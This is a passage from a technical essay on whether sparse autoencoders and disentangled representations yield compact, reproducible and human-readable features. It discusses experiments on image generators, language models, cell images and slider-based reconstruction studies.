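They also consider the opposite extreme, a list with one feature for every possible text of 128 tokens, and report that it needs 13,993 bits per token. Their own formula gives about 2,006. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, identifying the text takes 128 × 15.6, or about 1,999 bits, and the feature's strength takes another 7. They seem to have multiplied by 7 instead of adding it. The sparse autoencoder still has the shorter code, but by much less than they report, unless one also counts the bits needed to write out the enormous list.

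A small vocabulary fails this test if the shortest total description is either the raw numbers or a list with one entry per object. In the first case the features save nothing, and in the second the objects share no parts worth naming. Ayonrinde and colleagues tried the test on the handwritten digits of MNIST, using autoencoders of different sizes and sparsity but the same reconstruction error. The shortest description fell between the two extremes, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. In autoencoders with more active features, the features looked like dots and small fragments, and in those with fewer, they looked like whole digits from the training set. This result is encouraging, but digits are a favorable case because they really do consist of strokes, and the researchers judged the features by looking at a sample.

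Minimizing the number of active features can increase description length. In Grindrod's example of "blue square", suppose "blue" and "square" each occur in 10% of pictures, independently of each other. A dictionary with only these two features averages 0.20 active features per picture. Adding a third feature, "blue square", to use instead of the other two when both apply, lowers the average to 0.19. But stating which features are active then takes 0.95 bits per picture, up from 0.94. If instead 90% of blue things are square and 90% of square things are blue, the third feature lowers the description length to 0.60 bits and is worth having. Training that rewards only sparsity adds such features in both cases, which is one reason that features split as dictionaries grow.

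A vocabulary also needs fewer bits per picture if it includes a rule about which features can occur together. Suppose half of all pictures contain an animal and half of those animals are birds. Separate entries for "bird" and "other animal" take 1.62 bits per picture. Stating first whether there is an animal and then, only if there is, whether it is a bird takes 1.5 bits.

Ayonrinde and colleagues think features are readable only if their description is short and a person can understand each feature separately and then add up the explanations. Otherwise, a reader of 25,000 features might have to learn how each of about 312 million pairs interacts, which nobody could do. A linear decoder meets the second requirement, but only for the vectors it outputs.

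### Codes that keep the shape of the picture

The code of the autoencoder inside an image generator is a poor candidate for a small vocabulary of pictures, because its designers need a code that a second network can learn to produce. Some codes are much harder to produce than others, as Dieleman explains in *Generative modelling in latent space*. Removing all redundancy would give the shortest code, but it would also remove the patterns that the second network relies on. A small change in the picture could then change the whole code.

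Designers keep the grid of the original picture, but at a lower resolution. The networks that work best on images were built for grids and reuse the same weights at every position. A grid also lets designers train an autoencoder on small crops and then apply it to larger pictures. The drawback is that every area gets the same number of values, whether it contains a dog's head or empty sky.

Each position mostly stores local appearance. People notice small errors in a dog's eyes but can't tell one patch of grass from a slightly different one, so a good code records that there is grass in a certain place, and the decoder fills in the individual blades. The code doesn't record that the picture shows a dog in a field.

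FlexTok and a few other newer autoencoders encode a picture as a sequence instead of a grid. The sequence runs from coarse to fine because its end is randomly cut off during training. Simple pictures can then have shorter codes, and how error changes with the number of features kept is part of the design. Dieleman places these codes between "advanced pixels" and the high-level codes of early VAEs. Sound is usually encoded as a sequence in time, and he sees less agreement on how to build these codes. Audio researchers also more often reuse representations learned for other purposes, so feature counts from image codes may not apply to sound.

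### Dictionaries for image generators

Since the code is close to pixels, researchers look for features inside the network that produces it. In most current generators, that network is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step, usually guided by a text prompt. Researchers record the network's activations and train a sparse autoencoder on them.

Surkov, Wendler and colleagues did this for SDXL Turbo, which needs one to four steps, in *One-Step is Enough* (2024). The network has 11 blocks that take in information from the prompt. They picked the four that affect the picture most and trained a separate dictionary on what each of the four adds. The activations form a 16 × 16 grid with 1,280 numbers at each position, and each dictionary is used at every position. The table gives the percentage of variance that some of these dictionaries explain, using the paper's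 names for the blocks. The bit counts assume 7 bits for each strength.

| Features in the list | Active per position | Bits per position | down.2.1 | mid.0 | up.0.0 | up.0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 640 | 5 | 75 | 56.0 | 43.4 | 44.8 | 50.3 |
| 640 | 20 | 265 | 69.9 | 60.0 | 60.9 | 66.7 |
| 5,120 | 5 | 90 | 67.8 | 50.8 | 57.2 | 59.5 |
| 5,120 | 10 | 171 | 73.7 | 58.8 | 64.2 | 67.1 |
| 5,120 | 20 | 325 | 78.8 | 66.5 | 70.6 | 74.2 |

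A longer list can make the codes shorter. With 5,120 features, 10 active ones do about as well as 20 from a list of 640, and each position takes 171 bits instead of 265. But explained variance kept rising with both the length of the list and the number of active features, so nothing in this range suggests that the list is complete. For a whole picture, 10 features at each of 256 positions add up to as many as 2,560 activations per block, or about 44,000 bits. For their editing experiments, Surkov and colleagues chose dictionaries with 160 active features per position, or about 2,100 bits. That is well below the 8,960 bits for the raw numbers, but 160 features is still a long description of one position.

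When a model generates in many steps, it is also hard to decide how to count a feature that lasts for several of them. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, follow concepts as a picture forms, using a separate dictionary for each time step. The number of features then grows with the number of steps, unless one can match features across steps. Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, instead train one dictionary on the whole history of a position. For a layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a history consists of 1,280 numbers at each of six time steps. Their dictionary has 3,840 features, about 50 of which are active per history.

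A dictionary trained directly on these histories explained 58% of the variance. Yeung and colleagues argue that such a dictionary wastes features on whatever persists from one moment to the next. They instead predict each moment from the one before it with a linear formula, then train the dictionary on the first moment and on what the predictions miss. This version explained 47% of the variance in the original activations, but 31% of the variance in the unpredicted changes, compared with 18% for the direct version. It is therefore better at explaining *when* something enters the picture, but worse by the usual measure. The number of features needed depends on which errors matter.

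An autoencoder's dictionary can also have far fewer usable features than its size suggests. In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 150 sparse autoencoders on two image generators, varying the layer, the type of autoencoder and how the data was prepared. Some dictionaries reconstructed the activations accurately while making little use of their features. A feature counted as usable in the paper's search system only if it was active in at least 64 different pictures, but a feature that is rare in this sample may simply stand for something rare.

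### What happens when a feature changes

If the features specify what the decoder generates, changing one should change the picture in a predictable way. Surkov and colleagues tested this with pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "a cute little pig with big eyes" and the same prompt with a bunny. They generated both pictures from the same noise and ranked the features by how much more active they were in one picture than in the other. Then they removed some of the bunny's features, added some of the pig's, and finished generating the picture.

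The researchers scored the results by similarity to the new prompt and by distance from the original picture. In eight of nine types of edit, including changes of colour, pose and background, features gave more of the desired change than individual neurons did for the same disturbance. Features also beat a method that swaps the activations wholesale. The exception was deleting an object, which often reappeared elsewhere in the picture. The wholesale swap was still highly effective, and as the researchers transferred more features at normal strength, the difference between the two methods shrank to the autoencoder's reconstruction error.

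A single feature can also produce much of a desired change. Xu and colleagues describe each feature by the image patches that activate it most, and use an image-and-text model to find the feature that best matches a phrase such as "red dress". They then add that feature's direction to the activations within the outline of the dress. In 1,000 test cases, they compared this with a reference method that uses the activations of both the original picture and one generated with the desired property. In their best set-up, one feature achieved 86% of the reference method's gain in similarity to the phrase, but they chose how strongly to add the direction in each case after seeing which strength worked best. In one example, doubling the strength brought the dress no closer to the phrase but nearly doubled the change to the rest of the picture.

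Yeung and colleagues used features to detect a change rather than cause one. They switched the prompt partway through generation, for example from a cat to a tiger, and looked at the five features whose activity changed most. The timing of these features' activity identified when the switch happened in 60% of 1,160 cases, compared with 25% for guessing. But five features weren't enough to identify the kind of edit.

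### What the features leave out

The SDXL Turbo dictionaries in the table leave between 21% and 57% of the variance unexplained, and those for Stable Diffusion 1.5 leave 42% or 53%. These figures are for all the features in a dictionary. The features with good names almost certainly leave more unexplained on their own. In SDXL Turbo, Surkov and colleagues got usable captions from GPT-4o for only one of the four blocks, down.2.1, including "Yarn and Knitting Textiles" and "Eyewear: glasses and sunglasses". They found the captions unsatisfactory for the other three blocks, whose effects are subtler. The remaining seven blocks have no dictionary.

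Even for down.2.1, a caption only partly predicts when the feature will be used. Surkov and colleagues generated pictures from the 100 prompts most similar to each caption. On average, the feature was active somewhere in 60% of these pictures, compared with 6% for random prompts, and it covered more than a tenth of the picture in 40% of them. Some of the misses may be due to wrong captions or to pictures that didn't match their prompts.

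Unexplained variance is also a poor guide to how much of the picture is missing. Surkov and colleagues replaced each block's output in turn with the reconstruction from 5,120 features, 10 of them active, and compared the pictures before and after. On a scale from 0 to 765, the average pixel changed by 65 for down.2.1 and by 40 to 44 for the other blocks, which they call minor deviations. Down.2.1 caused the largest change even though its reconstruction was the best, presumably because the rest of the network depends more on what that block adds.

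The same gap in performance can look small or large depending on the metric. When Gao and colleagues inserted their largest autoencoder into GPT-4, it recovered 98.2% of the performance lost by setting the activations to zero. They distrust that figure because zeroing the activations does so much damage that even a bad reconstruction looks good by comparison. They prefer to measure the gap in training compute, and by that metric GPT-4 with the same autoencoder inserted performs like a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

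Successful edits don't close the gap either. If h is the original activation vector, ĥ the part the features reconstruct and r the rest, then h = ĥ + r. To keep reconstruction errors out of their experiments, Surkov and colleagues add a feature's direction d directly to h, which gives

ĥ + r + a·d,

where a is the strength of the edit. The whole of r is still there. A bunny with a pig's snout therefore owes part of its appearance to information that no feature in the dictionary describes. To find out what the vocabulary can build by itself, one would have to set r to zero in every block, keep only the named features, and look at the picture that comes out.

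## Whether training finds the same features twice

Reconstruction error measures how much of an output a list of features can rebuild, but not whether a second training run on the same data would produce the same list. For the grey rectangles, two different lists provably rebuild everything equally well.

### Two codes for the same rectangles

Fix the brightness at 0.5, so that only width and height vary, and standardise both by subtracting the average and dividing by the spread. If widths average 32 pixels with a spread of 10, a width of 42 becomes w = 1, and heights work the same way. Suppose that w and h are independent and that each follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve centred on 0 with a spread of 1. The probability density of a rectangle is then

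p(w, h) = (1/2π) · e^(−(w² + h²)/2).

Now replace the two features with

u = (w + h)/√2 and v = (w − h)/√2.

Squaring and adding gives u² + v² = w² + h². The change of axes is a rotation combined with a reflection, which leaves areas unchanged, so u and v have the same joint density as w and h and are therefore also independent standard normals.

The decoder needs only a small alteration:

D′(u, v) = D((u + v)/√2, (u − v)/√2).

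The new decoder works out w and h from u and v, then draws the rectangle as before. Paired with an encoder that outputs u and v, it copies every rectangle exactly as the original autoencoder does. Random codes also produce each rectangle equally often in both autoencoders, so no amount of data can favour one over the other.

A 42 by 42 rectangle has w = 1 and h = 1 (wide and tall) in one code, and u = 1.41 and v = 0 (large and evenly proportioned) in the other. A 42 by 22 rectangle has w = 1 and h = −1 (wide and low), or u = 0 and v = 1.41 (average in size and much wider than tall). A person can predict the picture from either description, and both are equally readable, so readability alone doesn't pick out one vocabulary. A VAE's independent noise can favour one pair of features, but that preference comes from the training method, not the data.

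### The impossibility theorem

This argument may depend on the bell curve. If widths and heights are spread evenly between a minimum and a maximum, the possible pairs fill a square, and rotating the axes turns it into a diamond. At the largest possible u, v has to be 0, so u and v are not independent and a method could detect the difference.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that the problem is more general. Let z be a code with at least two entries that are independent and have a density, p(z) = ∏ p(zᵢ). Then there are infinitely many reversible functions f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, but

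∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j

almost everywhere. In other words, every new feature depends on every old one.

One can build such a function for evenly spread features, such as a width and height that each run from 0 to 1. The function first replaces each value with the value at the same rank in a standard normal distribution, so 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.5 becomes 0. It then rotates the pair as before and converts the results back to ranks. A rectangle with width 0.9 and height 0.5 gets the new code (0.82, 0.82). Over all rectangles, the new features are again independent and evenly spread, and other angles of rotation give infinitely many more codes.

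A code that is perfectly disentangled if the true factors are z is completely entangled if they are f(z). Both sets of factors generate the same pictures, so a method trained only on pictures must fail in one of the two cases. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that infinite data wouldn't help. It also points out that the theorem covers arbitrary data and ignores whatever structure real processes have. The bent code, for example, is much harder to describe than width and height, and a method biased toward simple decoders might never learn it. But such a method must assume that its bias singles out one solution and that the true factors are of the kind it favors.

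### Twelve thousand models

Locatello and colleagues also measured how well the preferences built into the methods of the time worked. They trained six kinds of VAE, including β-VAE, at six strengths of regularisation, with 50 random seeds each, on seven collections of artificial or simple pictures, for a total of 12,600 models. A random seed fixes the network's starting weights and the other random parts of training. All the models had the same architecture and a code with ten entries.

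On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the disentanglement scores. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the seed accounted for the remaining 41%. A run with a good seed and a poor setting often scored higher than one with a bad seed and a good setting.

Luck in training matters less if people can recognise a good run, but Locatello and colleagues found no reliable way to do so without knowing the true factors. Reconstruction error and other scores that need no labels were not clearly related to disentanglement. They also chose the best setting on one dataset and tested it elsewhere. When the dataset and score stayed the same, the chosen setting did at least as well as a random one in 80.7% of trials. That fell to 59.3% on a randomly chosen dataset, and to 54.9%, barely better than chance, when the score was also chosen at random.

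These methods are old, and latent quantization has since scored much higher on some of the same kinds of pictures. But choosing a run remains difficult, since researchers still commonly use the true factors to pick their settings.

### Features that affect few outputs

One way to remove the ambiguity is to assume that each number in the output depends on only a few features. Moran and colleagues used this assumption in *Identifiable Deep Generative Models via Sparse Decoding* (2021) to prove identifiability for VAEs with a sparse decoder, according to *Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2026). *Mechanistic Independence* itself defines factors by what they do to the output, regardless of their probabilities, so its results still hold when the factors are statistically dependent, for instance when wide rectangles also tend to be tall.

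The rectangles show how such a condition selects axes. Suppose the decoder again blends the edge pixels, the brightness is fixed, and the rectangle is 40.5 pixels wide and 10.2 high. A small change in width affects the 11 pixels in the half-covered column on the right. A small change in height affects the 41 pixels in the partly covered row at the bottom. That makes 52 cases of a feature affecting a pixel, counting the corner pixel twice. If the features are u and v instead, each affects all 51 edge pixels, for a total of 102 cases.

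Matthes and colleagues prove identifiability under several conditions of this kind, including these:

- **Disjointness:** no two factors affect the same pixel. Width and height narrowly fail because they share the corner.
- **Mutual non-inclusion:** factors may share pixels, but the pixels of one never include all the pixels of another. Width and height meet this condition.
- **A sparsity gap:** every list that mixes the factors has more cases of a feature affecting a pixel. Here the best mixed list has 61 cases. It keeps width and combines height with just enough width to leave the corner unchanged.

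Each factor also has to be indivisible by the same standard, because otherwise a network could split it and recombine the parts. If these and some technical conditions hold, a learned decoder that produces the same objects and meets the same condition has the same factors, though their order and scales may differ. For example, "wide" could return as "narrow" or as the cube of the width, but not mixed with "tall".

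The conditions are restrictive. If brightness varies too, it affects all 451 lit pixels, including every pixel that width affects, so mutual non-inclusion fails. The sparsity gap also fails. Width, height and brightness have 503 cases in total, but replacing brightness with a feature that brightens the rectangle while narrowing it slightly can leave the right-hand column unchanged, which reduces the total to 492. A method that minimised the count would select this mixed feature over plain brightness.

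For scenes with several objects, Matthes and colleagues note that disjointness rules out shadows, reflections, transparency and partial occlusion. Their version for additive decoders also generally rules out shadows, reflections and occlusion. Mutual non-inclusion tolerates some overlap but fails for an object visible only in a reflection. If each object has a single feature, the sparsity gap is looser still and can fail only when more than half the affected pixels are shared. The gap is impractical to optimise directly, so they instead tested a penalty on pixels that several parts of the code affect strongly. On artificial data, the penalty worked when the overlap was small. With more overlap, training was more likely to get stuck in a poor solution, so a proof that the right solution is unique doesn't guarantee that training will reach it.

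### Decoders that preserve distances

Another approach restricts how far a decoder can stretch or squeeze its code. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) first distinguishes two properties. A model is statistically identifiable if every training run finds the same features, apart from some simple change. It is structurally identifiable if those features also match the true factors. If the rectangles come from separate choices of width and height, a model that learned u and v in every run would be statistically but not structurally identifiable.

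Suppose two trained autoencoders produce the same outputs and both decoders preserve distances exactly. The distance between any two codes then equals the distance between their outputs, which is the same in both runs. So the codes can differ only by a rotation, a reflection or a shift. Real decoders distort distances somewhat. If a small step in the code moves the output by at most 1 + L times its length and at least 1/(1 + L) times, Nelson and colleagues prove that the two codes match, after the best such transformation, to within

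ε = c · √(2L + L²) · Δ,

where c and Δ don't depend on the model. This guarantee improves slowly. Reducing L from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the root only from 0.46 to 0.14.

The "wide" and "large" features still differ by a rotation. To remove it, Nelson and colleagues apply independent component analysis (ICA), a standard method that rotates the axes to make the features as independent as possible. One version looks for features whose distributions are as unlike a bell curve as possible, because mixtures of independent quantities tend to look more like bell curves. A common measure of the difference, excess kurtosis, is 0 for a bell curve, −1.2 for evenly spread widths and heights, and −0.6 for u and v, so ICA selects width and height. If width and height are themselves normally distributed, every rotation scores 0 and ICA cannot choose between them.

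ICA therefore works on the difference between the square and the diamond, while the limit on stretching excludes the bent codes of the impossibility theorem. The full guarantee of finding the true factors holds only if they are independent and not normally distributed, the autoencoder reconstructs its inputs perfectly, and the real process that generates the data also nearly preserves distances. Our rectangles don't meet the last requirement well, because one extra pixel of width moves the image eight times as far at height 64 as at height 1, so the theorem guarantees little about them. Nelson and colleagues concede that the limit on stretching is hard to test in real networks, so they tested its consequences.

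One test compared two independently trained masked autoencoders, networks that learn to fill in hidden parts of their input. After the features were reordered to match as closely as possible, the codes differed by 0.197 of the code space's diameter. ICA reduced the difference to 0.145 without comparing the networks, and the best rigid transformation, which requires comparing them, reduced it to 0.109. The best linear map, which can also stretch the code, reduced it to 0.036, so much of the difference between these two networks is evidently not a rotation.

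ICA also raised a plain autoencoder's modularity score from 0.34 to 0.79 on Shapes3D, but only from 0.42 to 0.44 on the robot photographs of MPI3D. Nelson and colleagues report that the combination beats specialized methods on average, but they did not compare it with latent quantization, which did better on both datasets. Nelson and colleagues also used the true factors to choose how strongly to penalize large weights.

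### Separating biology from the microscope

The most practical test used pictures of cells. Biologists alter a gene, photograph the cells and look for an effect, but the pictures also vary between laboratories, microscopes and plates, the trays that hold the cells. Nelson and colleagues took the codes of OpenPhenom, a large masked autoencoder for such pictures, and trained a classifier on 80% of the plates to tell altered cells from unaltered ones. They tested it on the rest.

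They tried the original code, a "whitened" version whose entries are uncorrelated and vary equally, and the whitened version after ICA. As a control, they rotated the whitened code at random. The scores give the probability that the classifier ranks a random altered sample above a random unaltered one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Altered gene | Original | Whitened | Whitened, ICA | Whitened, random rotation |
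|---|---|---|---|---|
| CYP11B1 | 0.663 | 0.692 | 0.709 | 0.678 |
| EIF3H | 0.682 | 0.724 | 0.749 | 0.725 |
| HCK | 0.670 | 0.693 | 0.711 | 0.668 |
| MTOR | 0.663 | 0.690 | 0.705 | 0.679 |
| PLK1 | 0.803 | 0.811 | 0.815 | 0.792 |
| SRC | 0.660 | 0.694 | 0.706 | 0.676 |

The last three columns contain the same information, so the differences between them come from the choice of axes. The classifier uses decision trees, which split on one feature at a time and therefore work better when a single feature carries the relevant information. ICA also concentrated more of the information about the altered gene in the most useful quarter of the features.

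The gain from ICA over whitening alone is consistent but small, between 0.004 and 0.025. Nelson and colleagues conclude that ICA separates biological from technical variation. The results fit that conclusion but don't show what any individual feature stands for, or whether a biologist could name it.

### Sparse autoencoders from different seeds

In a sparse autoencoder, the sparsity rule favours some axes over others, since a rotated dictionary would usually need more active features. This gives some reason to expect two runs to learn the same features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested this by training autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed that set the starting weights.

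The features of two autoencoders come in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose first pair them one to one. An algorithm finds the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They do this once for the encoder's directions and once for the decoder's. A feature counts as shared if both pairings match it to the same feature and both similarities are at least 0.7.

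That threshold of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. The directions for "wide" and "large" are exactly 45 degrees apart, with a similarity of 0.707, so the test would barely count them as the same feature. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, unrelated directions are nearly at right angles, so a similarity of 0.7 is much higher than chance would produce, but it doesn't guarantee that two features have the same meaning.

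Two autoencoders trained on the small language model Pythia 160M with different random seeds shared only 42% of their roughly 33,000 features. On the larger Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with 131,000 features shared 30%. Comparing more seeds matched more features, but slowly. Among nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one had no match in the other eight.

Paulo and Belrose found that agreement between runs rose with longer training and fell with larger dictionaries or more active features. It was higher for older autoencoders with an L1 penalty than for those with TopK. Earlier studies of small L1 autoencoders had found that over 90% of features recurred, so agreement depends heavily on the autoencoder's type and size.

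Features found by only one run were less readable on average, but many had good descriptions. One responded to definite articles and other common words in formal legal language. Its description scored 0.91 out of 1 in an automatic test of how well it predicted when the feature was active. The most similar feature in the other autoencoder had a similarity of only 0.27 and responded to punctuation and short connecting words. A single run therefore evidently misses some readable features.

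Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the loss having many local optima, which are solutions that no small change can improve. The ambiguity between (w, h) and (u, v) is different because those two codes are exactly equally good. In a sparse autoencoder, one dictionary could be better than all the others, and training might still end at a different dictionary on each run.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

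In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether small dictionaries are just shorter versions of large ones, which would make size a minor choice. They "stitched" dictionaries together, adding a feature from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one, and measured the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the feature supplies something the smaller dictionary lacks. If it rises, the two dictionaries overlap and the stitched version adds the same information twice. In those cases, they used the new feature to replace its closest counterparts in the smaller dictionary.

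Both things happened in autoencoders for GPT-2 small. The larger autoencoder, with 1,536 features, had one for "make sure", for instance, while the most similar features in the smaller one, with 768, had a similarity of only about 0.3. When the "make sure" feature was active, the smaller autoencoder's squared error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger one's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52. With a similarity cut-off of 0.7, 657 of the larger autoencoder's features had no counterpart in the smaller one.

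Other features split as the dictionary grew. Leask and colleagues cite an earlier case in which a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, became three, one each for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. Splitting would be harmless if it only added detail, but some features in large dictionaries each resembled several features in a smaller one. These look like combinations of the "blue square" kind, which training for sparsity favors even when they add no information.

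Leask and colleagues then looked for parts inside the features by training a second sparse autoencoder, a "meta-SAE", on the 49,152 decoder directions of the first. It had 2,304 features and used about four of them for each direction. A feature for Albert Einstein split into features for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. The parts of a feature for the Android operating system included features for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Given only the descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right original feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

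The parts explain 55% of the variance in the directions, so "Einstein" is not simply the sum of its parts. The remaining 45% may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that a feature is indivisible just because a sparse autoencoder gave it its own entry. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single autoencoder size is likely to give a unique and complete list of indivisible features, and they advise researchers to try several sizes and choose by task.

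### More training data

Runs might also learn different features because they use too little training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares autoencoders trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million, using the same pairing method and threshold as Paulo and Belrose. The table gives results for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, with the older L1 type of autoencoder and with BatchTopK. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active features instead of the number for each input.

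| Type | Tokens | Encoder and decoder give the same partner | Shared feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| L1 | 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| L1 | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

Training on more data makes the features more like those of the reference, but good reconstruction requires much less data. Two autoencoders can perform almost equally well with mostly different features. Even the autoencoders trained on 5 million tokens preserved the language model's predictions nearly as well as the reference did, although only 2.2% of the BatchTopK features matched the reference's.

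The experiment varies the amount of data and not the seed, so it doesn't measure how far two full-size runs would agree. The runs also seem to have shared their starting weights. Ghosh and colleagues print three example pairs, and in two of them the feature has the same number in both autoencoders (2782 and 1507), which would be very unlikely with thousands of features and independent starts. Shared starting weights make agreement easier, so different seeds might well give lower figures. Paulo and Belrose raise the same concern about an earlier comparison in which autoencoders for neighbouring layers had all started from one seed.

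Features that start out the same in two autoencoders can still end up responding to different things. Feature 2782 responds to the word "average" and nearby mathematical expressions in the small-data autoencoder, but to mathematical formatting and code in the reference autoencoder.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the features of a small-data run and a full-data run converge as both receive more data, but the proof assumes that training finds the optimum and that only one set of features is optimal. Without those assumptions, more data may not make the features converge. Paulo and Belrose's Pythia autoencoders were trained on 8 billion tokens, 16 times as many as the full-data run, and shared only 42% of their features.

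### Uses that need a unique vocabulary

Two different vocabularies may still both be valid. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a sparse autoencoder's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than as the list of features the model truly uses. This works for the rectangles, because each pair, u and v or w and h, describes a rectangle completely, and anyone who knows u and v can calculate w and h.

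Two sparse dictionaries may not be related so simply, because each has readable features that the other lacks. Ghosh and colleagues cite *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* by Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) as evidence that the dictionaries may differ less than they appear to. They summarize it as finding that features that vary with the seed contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, and lie in small subspaces that recur from run to run. The runs would then differ mainly in their choice of axes within those subspaces, like the two codes for the rectangles.

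Copying, compressing or editing objects doesn't require unique features. Someone who wants a wider rectangle can raise w, or raise u and v together, and check the picture. Training a classifier may not require them either. Locatello and colleagues found no reliable sign that more disentangled codes let a classifier learn from fewer examples. However, the cell pictures show that good axes can help a classifier that uses one feature at a time.

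A claim about what one feature does by itself depends much more on the vocabulary. Raising "wide" while holding "tall" fixed makes a rectangle wider without changing its height, whereas raising "wide rather than tall" while holding "large" fixed makes it wider and shorter. Both are valid latent traversals, but only the first code directly shows what would happen in a process that sets width and height separately.

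Sometimes it is enough to identify groups of features. A biologist who wants to ignore differences between plates needs the technical features to stay separate from the biological ones, but the choice of axes within the technical group doesn't matter. Several theorems by Matthes and colleagues fit this case, because they allow a factor to have many dimensions and identify it only as a block.

Uniqueness matters most for claims about the whole dictionary of features. Paulo and Belrose recall the hope that researchers could list all of a language model's features and so verify, for example, that it will never lie. The absence of a deception feature from one dictionary is weak evidence for such a claim when training with another seed could produce one. Counts of a model's concepts are unreliable for the same reason, as are labels reused after retraining the autoencoder. Ghosh and colleagues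 recommend explicitly checking reproducibility whenever a study examines individual features. Researchers could train several autoencoders and keep only the features that recur, but they would lose readable features such as the one for legal language.

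## Whether people can read and use the features

The most direct way to test whether a code is readable is to give people the features and watch what they can do with them. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) did this in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* by asking people to steer a decoder by hand.

### Rebuilding a target with sliders

In interactive reconstruction, a participant sees two outputs of the same decoder. One is the target. The participant adjusts the other with sliders, one for each entry of its code, and tries to match the target as quickly as possible. Someone who understands the features can see that the shape is, say, too small, and move the right slider in the right direction.

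Ross and colleagues used dSprites, MNIST and a collection of their own, Sinelines. Each object in Sinelines is a series of 64 numbers, the sum of a straight line and a wave:

x_t = z₁t + z₂ + z₃ sin(z₄t + z₅).

The five factors are the line's slope and intercept and the wave's amplitude, frequency and phase.

For dSprites and Sinelines, the study compared a plain autoencoder, a VAE and a decoder that takes the true factors as its code. MNIST has no list of true factors, so the study replaced that decoder with three models: a β-TCVAE, a second β-TCVAE also trained on the digit labels, and InfoGAN, a GAN designed to separate the digit from its style without labels. The last two had buttons for choosing a digit as well as sliders.

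A match required 90% agreement between the two outputs, or 75% for MNIST. Participants could skip a target after 30 seconds, or 45 for MNIST. Each row of the table shows the average for 15 online workers. The error is the squared difference from the target, summed over the time spent and given in thousands, so errors can be compared only within a collection.

| Collection | Model | Targets reached | Difficulty (1 to 7) | Error |
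|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Plain autoencoder | 15% | 6.9 | 55.8 |
| dSprites | VAE | 51% | 6.2 | 60.1 |
| dSprites | True factors | 75% | 4.2 | 23.6 |
| Sinelines | Plain autoencoder | 34% | 5.9 | 163.5 |
| Sinelines | VAE | 63% | 4.1 | 59.6 |
| Sinelines | True factors | 83% | 4.0 | 52.0 |
| MNIST | Plain autoencoder | 38% | 5.6 | 15.7 |
| MNIST | VAE | 40% | 5.9 | 18.6 |
| MNIST | InfoGAN | 51% | 5.7 | 21.3 |
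| MNIST | β-TCVAE | 62% | 5.0 | 16.0 |
| MNIST | β-TCVAE with digit labels | 73% | 3.4 | 6.3 |

On dSprites and Sinelines, the models rank in the same order by completion rate as by disentanglement score. The gap between the plain autoencoder and the true factors is large and very unlikely to be due to chance. Even with the true factors, people gave up on a quarter of the dSprites targets.

The MNIST results give weaker support to the claim that training can produce readable features without labels, because the best model was trained with the digit labels. Among the models without labels, the β-TCVAE did best, with 62% against 38% for the plain autoencoder. A standard test on the published averages and spreads gives this difference a p-value of about 0.01. Ross and colleagues ran 435 tests and set their significance threshold at 0.00011, so the difference is suggestive at most.

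The length of the code matters too. With ten sliders instead of five, workers reached 35% of the targets with the plain autoencoder and 71% with the β-TCVAE that had labels. These averages probably understate the gap, because Ross and colleagues excluded anyone who reached none of the seven MNIST targets. The averages therefore cover only 42% of the workers who tried the plain autoencoder, compared with 88% of those who tried the β-TCVAE.

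A person can also reach the target without understanding anything. Participants who couldn't make sense of the sliders moved one at a time to wherever the agreement figure peaked. One found this so undemanding that they could have held a conversation at the same time. The trouble is that this blind strategy itself works better with some codes. For the 40 by 10 rectangle from the discussion of VAE noise, the squared error near the target is 2.5δ_w² + 10δ_h², where δ_w and δ_h are the remaining errors in width and height. With a slider for each, two moves finish the job. If the sliders control u = (w + h)/√2 and v = (w − h)/√2 instead, the error becomes

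6.25(δ_u² + δ_v²) − 7.5δ_uδ_v.

The best position for u now depends on where v is. Moving u there leaves an error of δ_u = 0.6δ_v, and the next move reduces δ_v to 0.6δ_u, so each move corrects only 40% of the remaining error. A code whose features act at right angles would therefore have a higher completion rate even if nobody understood it.

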